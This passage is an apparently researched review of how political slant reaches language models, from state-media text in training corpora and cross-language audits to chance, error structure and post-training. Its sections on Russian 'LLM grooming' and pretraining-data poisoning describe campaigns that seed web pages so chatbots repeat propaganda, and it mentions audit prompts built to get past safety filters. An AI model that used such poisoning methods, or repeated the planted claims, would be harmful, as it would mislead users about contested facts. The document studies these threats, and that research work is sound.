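An experiment can show what would happen if the corpus were different, which a correlation cannot. In an early experiment in 2023, Feng and others trained language models on partisan text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reflected the political biases of their corpora and carried those biases into detecting hate speech and misinformation.

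*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough attempt to follow a slant from its source to a commercial chatbot. It examined two Chinese collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripted or selected. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

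In their first study, Waight and colleagues searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. They counted the five-word sequences in each document and compared the counts using cosine similarity, which Caliskan and colleagues also used for word embeddings. They treated a score of at least 0.2 as a match, a level of overlap at which human readers generally suspected copying.

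About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched. Documents mentioning football or the weather matched at a similar rate. For documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the term. The next-word formula implies that these higher rates matter more than the overall rate when a user asks about the Communist Party.

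Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison slightly overstates the gap, because it counts copied state text anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the state material was 12 times as common. Only 12 percent of the documents that matched state material came from a known government or news site, so a developer who filtered out those sites would miss most of it.

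Companies do not reveal whether they trained on text like this, so the second study looked for signs that commercial models had memorised it. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media and gave the first ten words of each to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. They counted a phrase as completed if the model's continuation was at least a near copy of the real ending. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as many as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

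The models had very probably seen the state phrases in training rather than completing them by guesswork, because these phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones by a standard measure of uncertainty. Being able to recite a slogan is still quite different from giving a slanted answer to a question.

### Training a model on the scripts

The third study tested whether the text changes the answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. Llama 2 suited the purpose because its original corpus contained very little Chinese. They did this separately with three collections:

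- scripted news
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, with state-coordinated material removed

Every version then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training.

After retraining on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time. The other two collections shifted the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one retrained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The model retrained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one retrained on scripted news answered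 that China is a democratic country.

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful part of the design. Both collections are Chinese news about similar events, so the difference in their effects comes from the scripts themselves rather than from better Chinese or more exposure to Chinese politics.

The size of that effect in a commercial model is unknown. The 80 percent figure is how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable, whether the difference was a slight change in tone or a complete reversal. Training order also matters because models are more strongly influenced by what they process last. In this experiment the state text came after all the other pretraining, whereas a company would normally mix such text in with trillions of other tokens.

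The slant was strongest when Waight and colleagues prompted the model in Chinese. It carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent Korean, all of which share some written characters with simplified Chinese. English answers changed as well. If commercial models were trained on the same material, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

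### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues tested that prediction in their fourth study. They put 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from which language. On average, 75.3 percent of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, no different from chance.

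When a model replaced the assistants as judge, the gap also appeared in larger models and was wider there. The answer to the Chinese prompt won 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. It won 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Asking in Chinese also tended to produce more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, but made no consistent difference to answers about Britain or the United States.

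State media may not be the cause of this gap. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without government direction. The model may also use the language of a question to infer who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a single sentence about the user's politics could change the answers substantially, and a question in Chinese suggests a Chinese user. The Llama 2 experiment shows that scripted text can produce such a gap, but not that it produced this one.

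The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with 822 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 real questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. Of the political requests that Waight and colleagues sampled from WildChat, 30 percent asked for information or opinions, and half asked for text such as school essays or work documents. Some of the slant may reach people who read those texts but never consulted a chatbot.

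In the sixth study, which went beyond China, Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their official language, so that one government's policy could dominate the news in that language. They asked about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured the people in power. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were similar to the English ones or slightly more critical.

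This is evidence against some alternative explanations. If models were flattering users by praising their country, they should praise Norway to Norwegians as much as Turkmenistan to Turkmens. The pattern also disappeared when the questions in these languages concerned the United States or China, so it does not come from a generally kinder tone in some languages. But press freedom correlates with wealth, education and the amount of text online, and 37 countries are too few to separate the effects of all of these. Citizens of an unfree country may also censor themselves, which would slant the corpus even without scripted articles. That slant would still be an effect of government control, though not of state-coordinated media.

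Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best fits all six. They identify two main limitations. Their collections capture only part of what the state directs and almost none of its indirect influence, so the match rates are probably too low. Also, nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state-controlled text.

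The paper spent almost a year and a half in review. By the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested, so the researchers repeated several of the studies, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026). In *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again shows more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

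The gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro was small, at 59 percent, where 50 would mean no difference, but the model's English answers about China were already strongly favourable. A comparison between languages can therefore miss a slant that is present in all of a model's answers. The replications also left out questions that a model refused to answer, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of those in the cross-national test.

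*Memorization Evidence* records more memorised phrases in the newer models. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write four times as much, which gave them more chances to produce a match. The comparison within each model is more reliable, and it still shows the state phrases coming up more often than general web text.

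A favourable answer can still be true. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested for falsehoods directly by asking 11 chatbots about ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China users. Half of the claims were about Taiwan. The chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English, so at least some of the difference between their answers in the two languages is in factual accuracy.

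### State media in smaller languages

Waight and colleagues expect a powerful institution to have the most influence where it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent phrasing, and writes in a language with few other sources. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a dataset that shows where the last condition holds. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion, two widely used training corpora, for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

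State media made up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl. In some smaller languages, the share was far higher:

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Of these, from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
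| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A high share of state media does not always indicate propaganda. The category includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and such broadcasters supply the Norwegian and Māori pages. A state-controlled outlet also does not necessarily support the government its readers live under. For example, the classification that Li and colleagues used has, since 2025, counted the American agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled.

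For Chinese, the share was only 0.2 percent, compared with the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found, but the two teams measured different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. Only 12 percent of the copied text they found came from known government or news sites, and 12 percent of 1.64 percent is about 0.2 percent, close to Li and colleagues' figure. The corpora and the lists of sites differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting websites may seriously understate how much state text a corpus contains. The figures for Uyghur and Khmer could be too low for the same reason.

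Li and colleagues also found that, among state media pages in the English corpus, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. They applied the 2025 classification to every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent. The increase was steepest after mid-2024, mainly because independent outlets began to block the programs that collect web pages. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Publishers may have good reasons to withhold their journalism from AI companies, but doing so increases the share of text that comes from publishers who don't.

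### Propaganda written for machines

The influence that Waight and colleagues describe may be unintended. They have no evidence that governments meant to affect language models in the past, and most of the Chinese articles were presumably written for Chinese readers. Russian operations since then seem to have been aimed at chatbots.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's sites from their corpus. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce no journalism of their own. Meduza's *Russian disinformation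 network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's main purpose was probably to influence AI systems, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

Leaked documents provide firmer evidence of intent, though not of results, in another Russian operation. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. They include plans for websites resembling Wikipedia, news outlets and fake think tanks, meant to influence both search engines and chatbots. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). The agency set up at least three such sites for Armenia, but the hosting company blocked them.

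Some of this material has reached the archives that developers use to build training corpora. *Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) reports an audit that found Pravda content in Common Crawl and signs that language models had ingested it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found in laboratory tests that planted claims could shift the preferences of small base models, but that ordinary post-training removed most of the shift in the larger of these models. The largest had 1.3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for commercial systems.

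Measurements of how often chatbots repeat pro-Russian claims vary widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that 33.55 percent of responses repeated the claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent gave no answer. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large gave 128 answers each and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 and 71 percent of them, respectively.

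Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition of Kremlin claims than NewsGuard did. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on such claims, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claim, and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site. Most of those references came with some warning or doubt, though a third presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports". They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation.

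Thirteen questions are a small sample, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reported that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attributed the earlier alarm mainly to audits that used too few models and questions.

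The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. GDI chose "data voids", subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites came from narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from questions about broad claims that the press had widely debunked. So a chatbot may be fairly reliable on the war in general but unreliable on an invented story about a particular village. The lower figures are the better guide to what most users will see, though a propagandist who chooses the subject can achieve results closer to the higher ones.

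Data voids and grooming are compatible, although Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to grooming. Someone who invents a story also creates the data void around it, since no reputable outlet has reason to cover an event that never happened. Nearly every document on the subject then makes the same claim, so that claim's share in the training formula is close to 1 however few documents there are.

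Most of these audits can't show that the propaganda got in through training, though, because the chatbots could search the web. GDI attributes its results to what they retrieved. Retrieval can shift answers without any change to a model's weights. When Li and colleagues gave four models articles from a country's state media and asked them about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. A company can quickly block a website from its search results, but it may have to retrain a model to remove what the model learned from that site. Running the same questions with web search switched off would help show whether the propaganda comes from training or retrieval.

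## When a model can correct errors in its training text and when it cannot

A model can be more accurate than the text it learned from. People who write about the same subject often make different mistakes, so a model that follows the most common answer can avoid most of them. This fails when the writers share a mistake, as they may if they read the same newspaper or belong to the same party.

### Majority votes and temperature

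Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question of fact. Each has a 60 percent chance of being right, and none has consulted the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four people are right. With 101 such people, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if they all copy their answer from one person, the figure stays at 60 percent however many there are. Partial copying can also keep the figure at 60 percent. For example, if three of the original five share a source, they always form a majority, so the other two make no difference.

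A language model can hold a similar vote among its sources. Pretraining gives it probabilities that roughly match the shares of text, and a setting called temperature controls how closely the output sticks to the most common answer. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

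At a temperature of 1, a 60/40 split stays the same. At 0.5, it becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69/31 after rescaling, and at 0.25 it becomes about 84/16. Near zero, the model always gives the more common answer, as in the earlier tax example.

In this formula, lowering the temperature makes the majority answer more likely whether or not it is true. If 60 percent of the documents are right about whether a drug works, a temperature of 0.25 makes the model right 84 percent of the time, but if 60 percent are wrong, the model is wrong 84 percent of the time. On a question of values there is no error to remove, so lowering the temperature only strengthens the lean, and a later model trained on the output will start with that stronger lean. In practice the effect is less exact, because temperature acts on one token at a time and a model can express the same opinion in many ways.

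A model can favor the right answer even when most of its training documents are wrong, if their errors are scattered. Suppose 40 percent of documents give the correct date of a battle, and the other 60 percent are divided equally among six wrong dates. A model that has learned these proportions will give the correct date 73 percent of the time when sampled at a temperature of 0.5. If all the mistaken documents gave the same wrong date, that figure would fall to 31 percent, even though the same share of documents would be wrong.

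### Models that outperform their sources

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on chess. They trained small models, each with 50 million weights, on records of human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of a game record, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. They then rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish.

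With the temperature near zero, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Most of the benefit came from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea of a majority vote, since a weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, and different players blunder at different moments.

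The chess model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because in common positions the moves varied less in the higher-rated games. This is plausible, but it rests on three models, and a model with 50 million weights may have been too small to play much better than 1500.

They also proved that, in their setting, a model can outperform its best source only at a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 1, a model that perfectly matches its corpus is an average of its sources, and an average cannot beat the best of them. The proof assumes that every source is equally likely to have written about every question, which is untrue of the web.

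*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. A hypothetical doctor and economist are each right 90 percent of the time on their own subject and 50 percent on the other's, which averages to 70 percent across both subjects. If each writes 80 percent of the text on their own subject, a model that merely matches the text will be right 82 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82), more often than either of them, with no change in temperature. If each instead writes 80 percent of the text on the other's subject, the model's accuracy falls to 58 percent.

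Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection", and for two sources a and b they proved that it requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well a source does on a question, g is the source's share of the text on that question, and E is the average over all questions. In words, sources must tend to write more about the questions they answer more accurately.

In one experiment, researchers built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts. Even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, a model trained on paragraphs from enough experts became almost perfectly accurate, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. The model became less accurate as they wrote more about what they didn't know.

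The same network also removed errors by majority vote, which Abreu and colleagues call "skill denoising". They gave each of 100 experts the right answer to only 20 percent of questions and randomly chosen wrong answers to the rest. At a temperature of zero, the trained model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. A model can also combine facts when no single expert knows them all, such as when one expert knows the town where someone was born and another knows which country that town is in. This "skill generalization" was harder. The model answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, and over 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule.

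Political text often fails the condition for skill selection. People who believe in a conspiracy may write about it every day, while the specialists who could refute it spend their time on other work. A propagandist who fills a data void supplies nearly all the text on the subject, and all of that text is false. On topics like these, a model that adopts the views of the most prolific writers will be less accurate than one that adopts nobody's views.

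### Random and coherent errors

In all these examples, the correct answer has an advantage, either because it appears more often or because the errors are scattered. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed the frequency advantage to see whether training would still favour the truth. Each corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice in the same format and style, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

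One corpus contained random errors, which varied from problem to problem. Another contained coherent errors, which followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch on each corpus and measured how much probability they assigned to right versus wrong solutions.

Researchers usually do this by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. Krestnikov argues that this exaggerates a model's preference for the truth. In the random corpus, each problem had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions. A model that had learned only that half of all solutions are wrong might give the correct one a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution would win every comparison, although the model had no preference for correct solutions as a group. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions:

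share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(wrong_i))

A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, however many wrong solutions there are.

| Model size (weights) | Random errors: correct solution beats one wrong solution | Random errors: summed share | Coherent errors: summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
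| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, nine points more than the solution's frequency in the corpus would predict. The model therefore preferred the truth, but by far less than the usual comparison suggests. Smaller models spread some probability over solutions that never appeared in the corpus, and the summed measure counts all of that probability against the correct solution, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred mistakes.

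No model favoured the correct solution when the errors in its training text were coherent. The scores fell slightly below 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 percent. When the largest models solved new problems by writing out their most likely answer, those trained with random errors got 52.8 percent right, and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5 percent.

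A natural explanation is compression, because learning to predict text is mathematically equivalent to learning to store it in less space. A model can store a false rule in as little space as a true one, but it has to memorise random mistakes one by one. Krestnikov defended this explanation in the first version of the paper but withdrew it in the current version, because two experiments that seemed to support it failed under the summed measure.

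In one experiment, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's success rate in single comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, but its summed share stayed at 48 percent. The apparent improvement came entirely from dividing the wrong solutions' probability between two versions. The other experiment used a single false rule but increased the number of constants that had to be stored for it from 1 to 64. If models disfavour errors that take more capacity to store, the summed share should have risen. At the largest size, it fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent.

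That second experiment also showed that a consistent error does not always survive. The simplest version of its false rule was perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution still got more than half of the probability at every model size. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this mattered.

The predictability of the errors seems to matter more than how much storage they need. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer received about 55 to 57 percent of the probability when the wrong answers in the corpus were random. It received only 43 to 45 percent when one visible digit of the problem determined the wrong answer, so that a model could learn which mistake to expect. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the specific wrong answer in the corpus. In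 the models with 474 million weights, it received 65 percent of their combined probability. The drop may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than a shift towards the false system.

Frequent errors in the training text easily override any preference the model has for the truth. When 60 percent of the training solutions followed a coherent false rule, the model preferred the false solution to the correct one in 72 percent of cases. When 80 percent followed it, the figure rose to 90 percent.

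### How far ideology resembles coherent error

An ideology can supply answers to many questions from a few premises. A writer who assumes that the government never fails will blame a bad harvest on saboteurs and a protest on foreign agents, and a reader who notices the pattern can guess what that writer will say about a power cut. State-coordinated media is a real example, because many newspapers following the same script make the same errors. In Krestnikov's experiments, training removes little of this kind of error, and a majority vote makes it worse once it is common enough.

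But a false account of a harvest may be easier for a model to correct than a false rule of arithmetic. Each problem in Krestnikov's corpora stood alone, so nothing else in them contradicted the false rule. A failed harvest also leaves traces in grain prices, import statistics, letters and foreign newspapers, and the official story may conflict with what a model has learned about how those fit together. Krestnikov also tested a version of the corpus with chained verification, and it did make models rank correct solutions higher against coherent errors. That version has not been measured with the summed share, though, so it is unclear how much such links help.

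Real ideologies are also less consistent than a rule of algebra. Parties reverse their policies, allies contradict each other, and official histories change when leaders do. A model might treat some of these contradictions like random errors. A corpus usually contains several rival ideologies, each with its own predictable answers. Where they disagree about values, training has no correct answer to favour.

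Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and the experiments are better evidence about pretraining than about ideology. They undermine the assumption that a large enough corpus will correct itself, but they can't show how often political distortion is coherent enough to survive. They also deliberately leave out information about who wrote the text, which is abundant in real text.

### Cues to reliability

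*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models learn to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, much as a careful reader gives a medical journal more weight than an anonymous leaflet. Reliable sources tend to resemble one another, perhaps in their formal style or in the facts they agree on. A model can use these resemblances to group them into what the paper calls a truthful "persona", and then predict what a source of that kind would write, even on a subject where most documents are wrong.

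Researchers trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to 80 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39 percent of its answers as truthful before this training and 74 percent after it. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10 percent. Training on ordinary quiz questions produced no improvement, so the benefit didn't come from general practice at answering questions.

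Learning that blood type doesn't determine personality cannot teach a model about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general. A switch towards a truthful persona is a reasonable explanation. However, part of the result could come from the model learning to answer "no" more often. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA because many of its questions contain a false assumption. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 percent, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure.

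Joshi and colleagues also trained a small model on equations that each began with a label naming a simulated author. Every operation had a true and a false meaning. Some authors nearly always used the true meanings, and others nearly always used the false ones. The model gave truthful answers for a truthful author even on an operation it had never seen that author use. It did not generalize this way when different authors were truthful about different operations, so that no group was reliable overall.

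This suggests that putting the publisher's name before every document in pretraining would make it easier for a model to learn which publishers' claims agree with other evidence. But a newspaper can be accurate about football and the weather and still distort news about its government. A model that learned from the weather reports that the newspaper is reliable might also treat its political coverage as reliable.

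Style can mislead a model in the same way. Krestnikov cites *Formality is Favored*, a 2024 study by Li, Cao and others, as showing that models given conflicting claims follow the more formal and polished text. That may be a good rule for choosing between an encyclopedia and a forum post, but it is a poor one when the choice is between a ministry's press release and a witness's badly spelled account of what happened.

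In the equation experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read answers from the model's internal activity. The classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer, whichever author's label came first. The model seemed to compute both and then select one. If large models do the same, a model that repeats a falsehood may still contain the correct answer, and later training would only need to change which answer it gives.

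### Models trained on historical text

Cues about which sources are reliable don't help a model when every source is wrong. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a model could not be truthful in a context where its corpus contains no true statements. Researchers can study this problem using historical text, because we now know that some assumptions shared by nearly everyone in an earlier period were mistaken. Several teams have trained models only on text written before a chosen date, in languages including English, Polish (*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026)) and classical Chinese.

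One of the best-known projects is Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich whose training text ends at dates between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain that they did not tell a modern chatbot to pretend it was 1913 because it has already learned how events turned out, and no prompt can fully remove that knowledge. They report that models with a real cut-off reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their period more reliably than a modern model told to pretend.

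Other developers describe this tendency to absorb the views in the training text as a hazard. The model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), trained on pre-modern Chinese works, reproduces their views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) warns that Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931, reflects the values of that text and may offend users.

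These are developers' descriptions rather than measurements, but an experiment with 240 people gives them some indirect support. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), participants predicted how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge morally contested situations. Afterwards, the Talkie group was less inclined than the GPT-5.5 group to believe that people in the past were more moral than people today. Presumably they found Talkie's judgments worse than they had expected. Yakura and colleagues caution that this does not establish what people in 1930 believed. Göttlich and colleagues also warn that surviving and digitised archives overrepresent some groups and countries.

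It is harder to tell whether a model can get beyond the assumptions of its period, and the best-known attempts to find out concern physics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on the results. Given observations that had puzzled physicists, Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, imitating the language of its sources without connecting the observations.

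*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that failures of this kind are built into language models. On this view, the models can generalise from examples and deduce consequences from premises, but cannot invent the new premises that a scientific revolution needs.

Hla's result is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because historical models are not very capable. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on easy school science questions. A model of pre-1900 text with 3.3 billion weights got 37 percent right, while a modern model of similar size got 77 percent. Some of that gap comes from questions about things that nobody knew in 1900, but a model this weak would probably miss relativity even if language models could in principle discover it. 张 also reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős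 had made 80 years earlier. Current systems can evidently reach conclusions that contradict an expert's expectation, at least where a proof can settle the matter.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends such historical tests because researchers know that a simple theory could be found. Political assumptions are harder to test this way. A model trained on text from before 1913 will have seen arguments for and against women's suffrage, so supporting it would not show that the model had reasoned beyond the views of its period. The test would have to give the model evidence against an assumption that almost nobody disputed at the time.

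A little evidence suggests that a prompt can get a historical model to do something its training text doesn't cover. Levine and colleagues showed Talkie examples of programs in Python, a language invented decades after the model's cut-off, and asked it to write others. Talkie managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, it correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Revising a belief found throughout billions of words of training text would be a much greater departure from that text.

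Any such test also has to rule out modern influences on the model. Talkie could describe the United Nations and the division of Germany because its corpus included some later text that was misdated or came from a modern editor's notes. Post-training added more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score Talkie's answers, and they accept that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period. After post-training, an earlier version answered in the style of an internet list.

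Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking every example answer from documents written before 1913. They also rejected any answer containing a word that wasn't in its source passage, except for a short list of grammatical words. Without such precautions, a surprisingly modern opinion from a 1930 model may come from the 2026 model that graded it.

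## How post-training adds, removes or redirects slant

Post-training brings new opinions into every chatbot, as it did on a smaller scale with Talkie. These opinions come from the people or models that write the example answers, rate the outputs and set the rules. Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot's slant comes mainly from this stage or from the corpus.

### How opinions enter

Example answers can change a model's positions very quickly, even when nobody chose them for their politics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular collections of example answers, WildChat (real ChatGPT conversations) and Alpaca (tasks and answers generated by a language model). During training they repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

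Developers use the WildChat and Alpaca collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a view on immigration. Training on WildChat raised one small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on the topic by 38 percentage points, and almost all of this change came in the first 9 percent of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points. The models had picked up the manner of the examples, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, while 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca answers supported whatever was under discussion.

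Most developers then train on comparisons, which are pairs of answers to the same request with the better one marked. A common method fits a reward model, like the one OpenAI used to predict its raters' choices, and trains the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training as

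P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is its reward, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For two competing answers A and B, Z cancels out:

log [P_new(A) / P_new(B)] = log [P_old(A) / P_old(B)] + β · [r(A) − r(B)]

The left side is the log-odds of A over B, so training adds the weighted difference in reward to the old log-odds. The model that calls the tax a success 60 percent of the time starts with log-odds of 0.41. If the raters like both answers equally, training adds nothing and the figure stays at 60 percent. A small preference for "success" that adds 1 raises it to 80 percent, and a larger one that adds 3 raises it to 97 percent. A preference for "failure" that subtracts 0.41 produces an even split, and anything stronger reverses the lean. Real training only approximates this,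 but the formula shows how the same procedure can strengthen, remove or reverse a slant.

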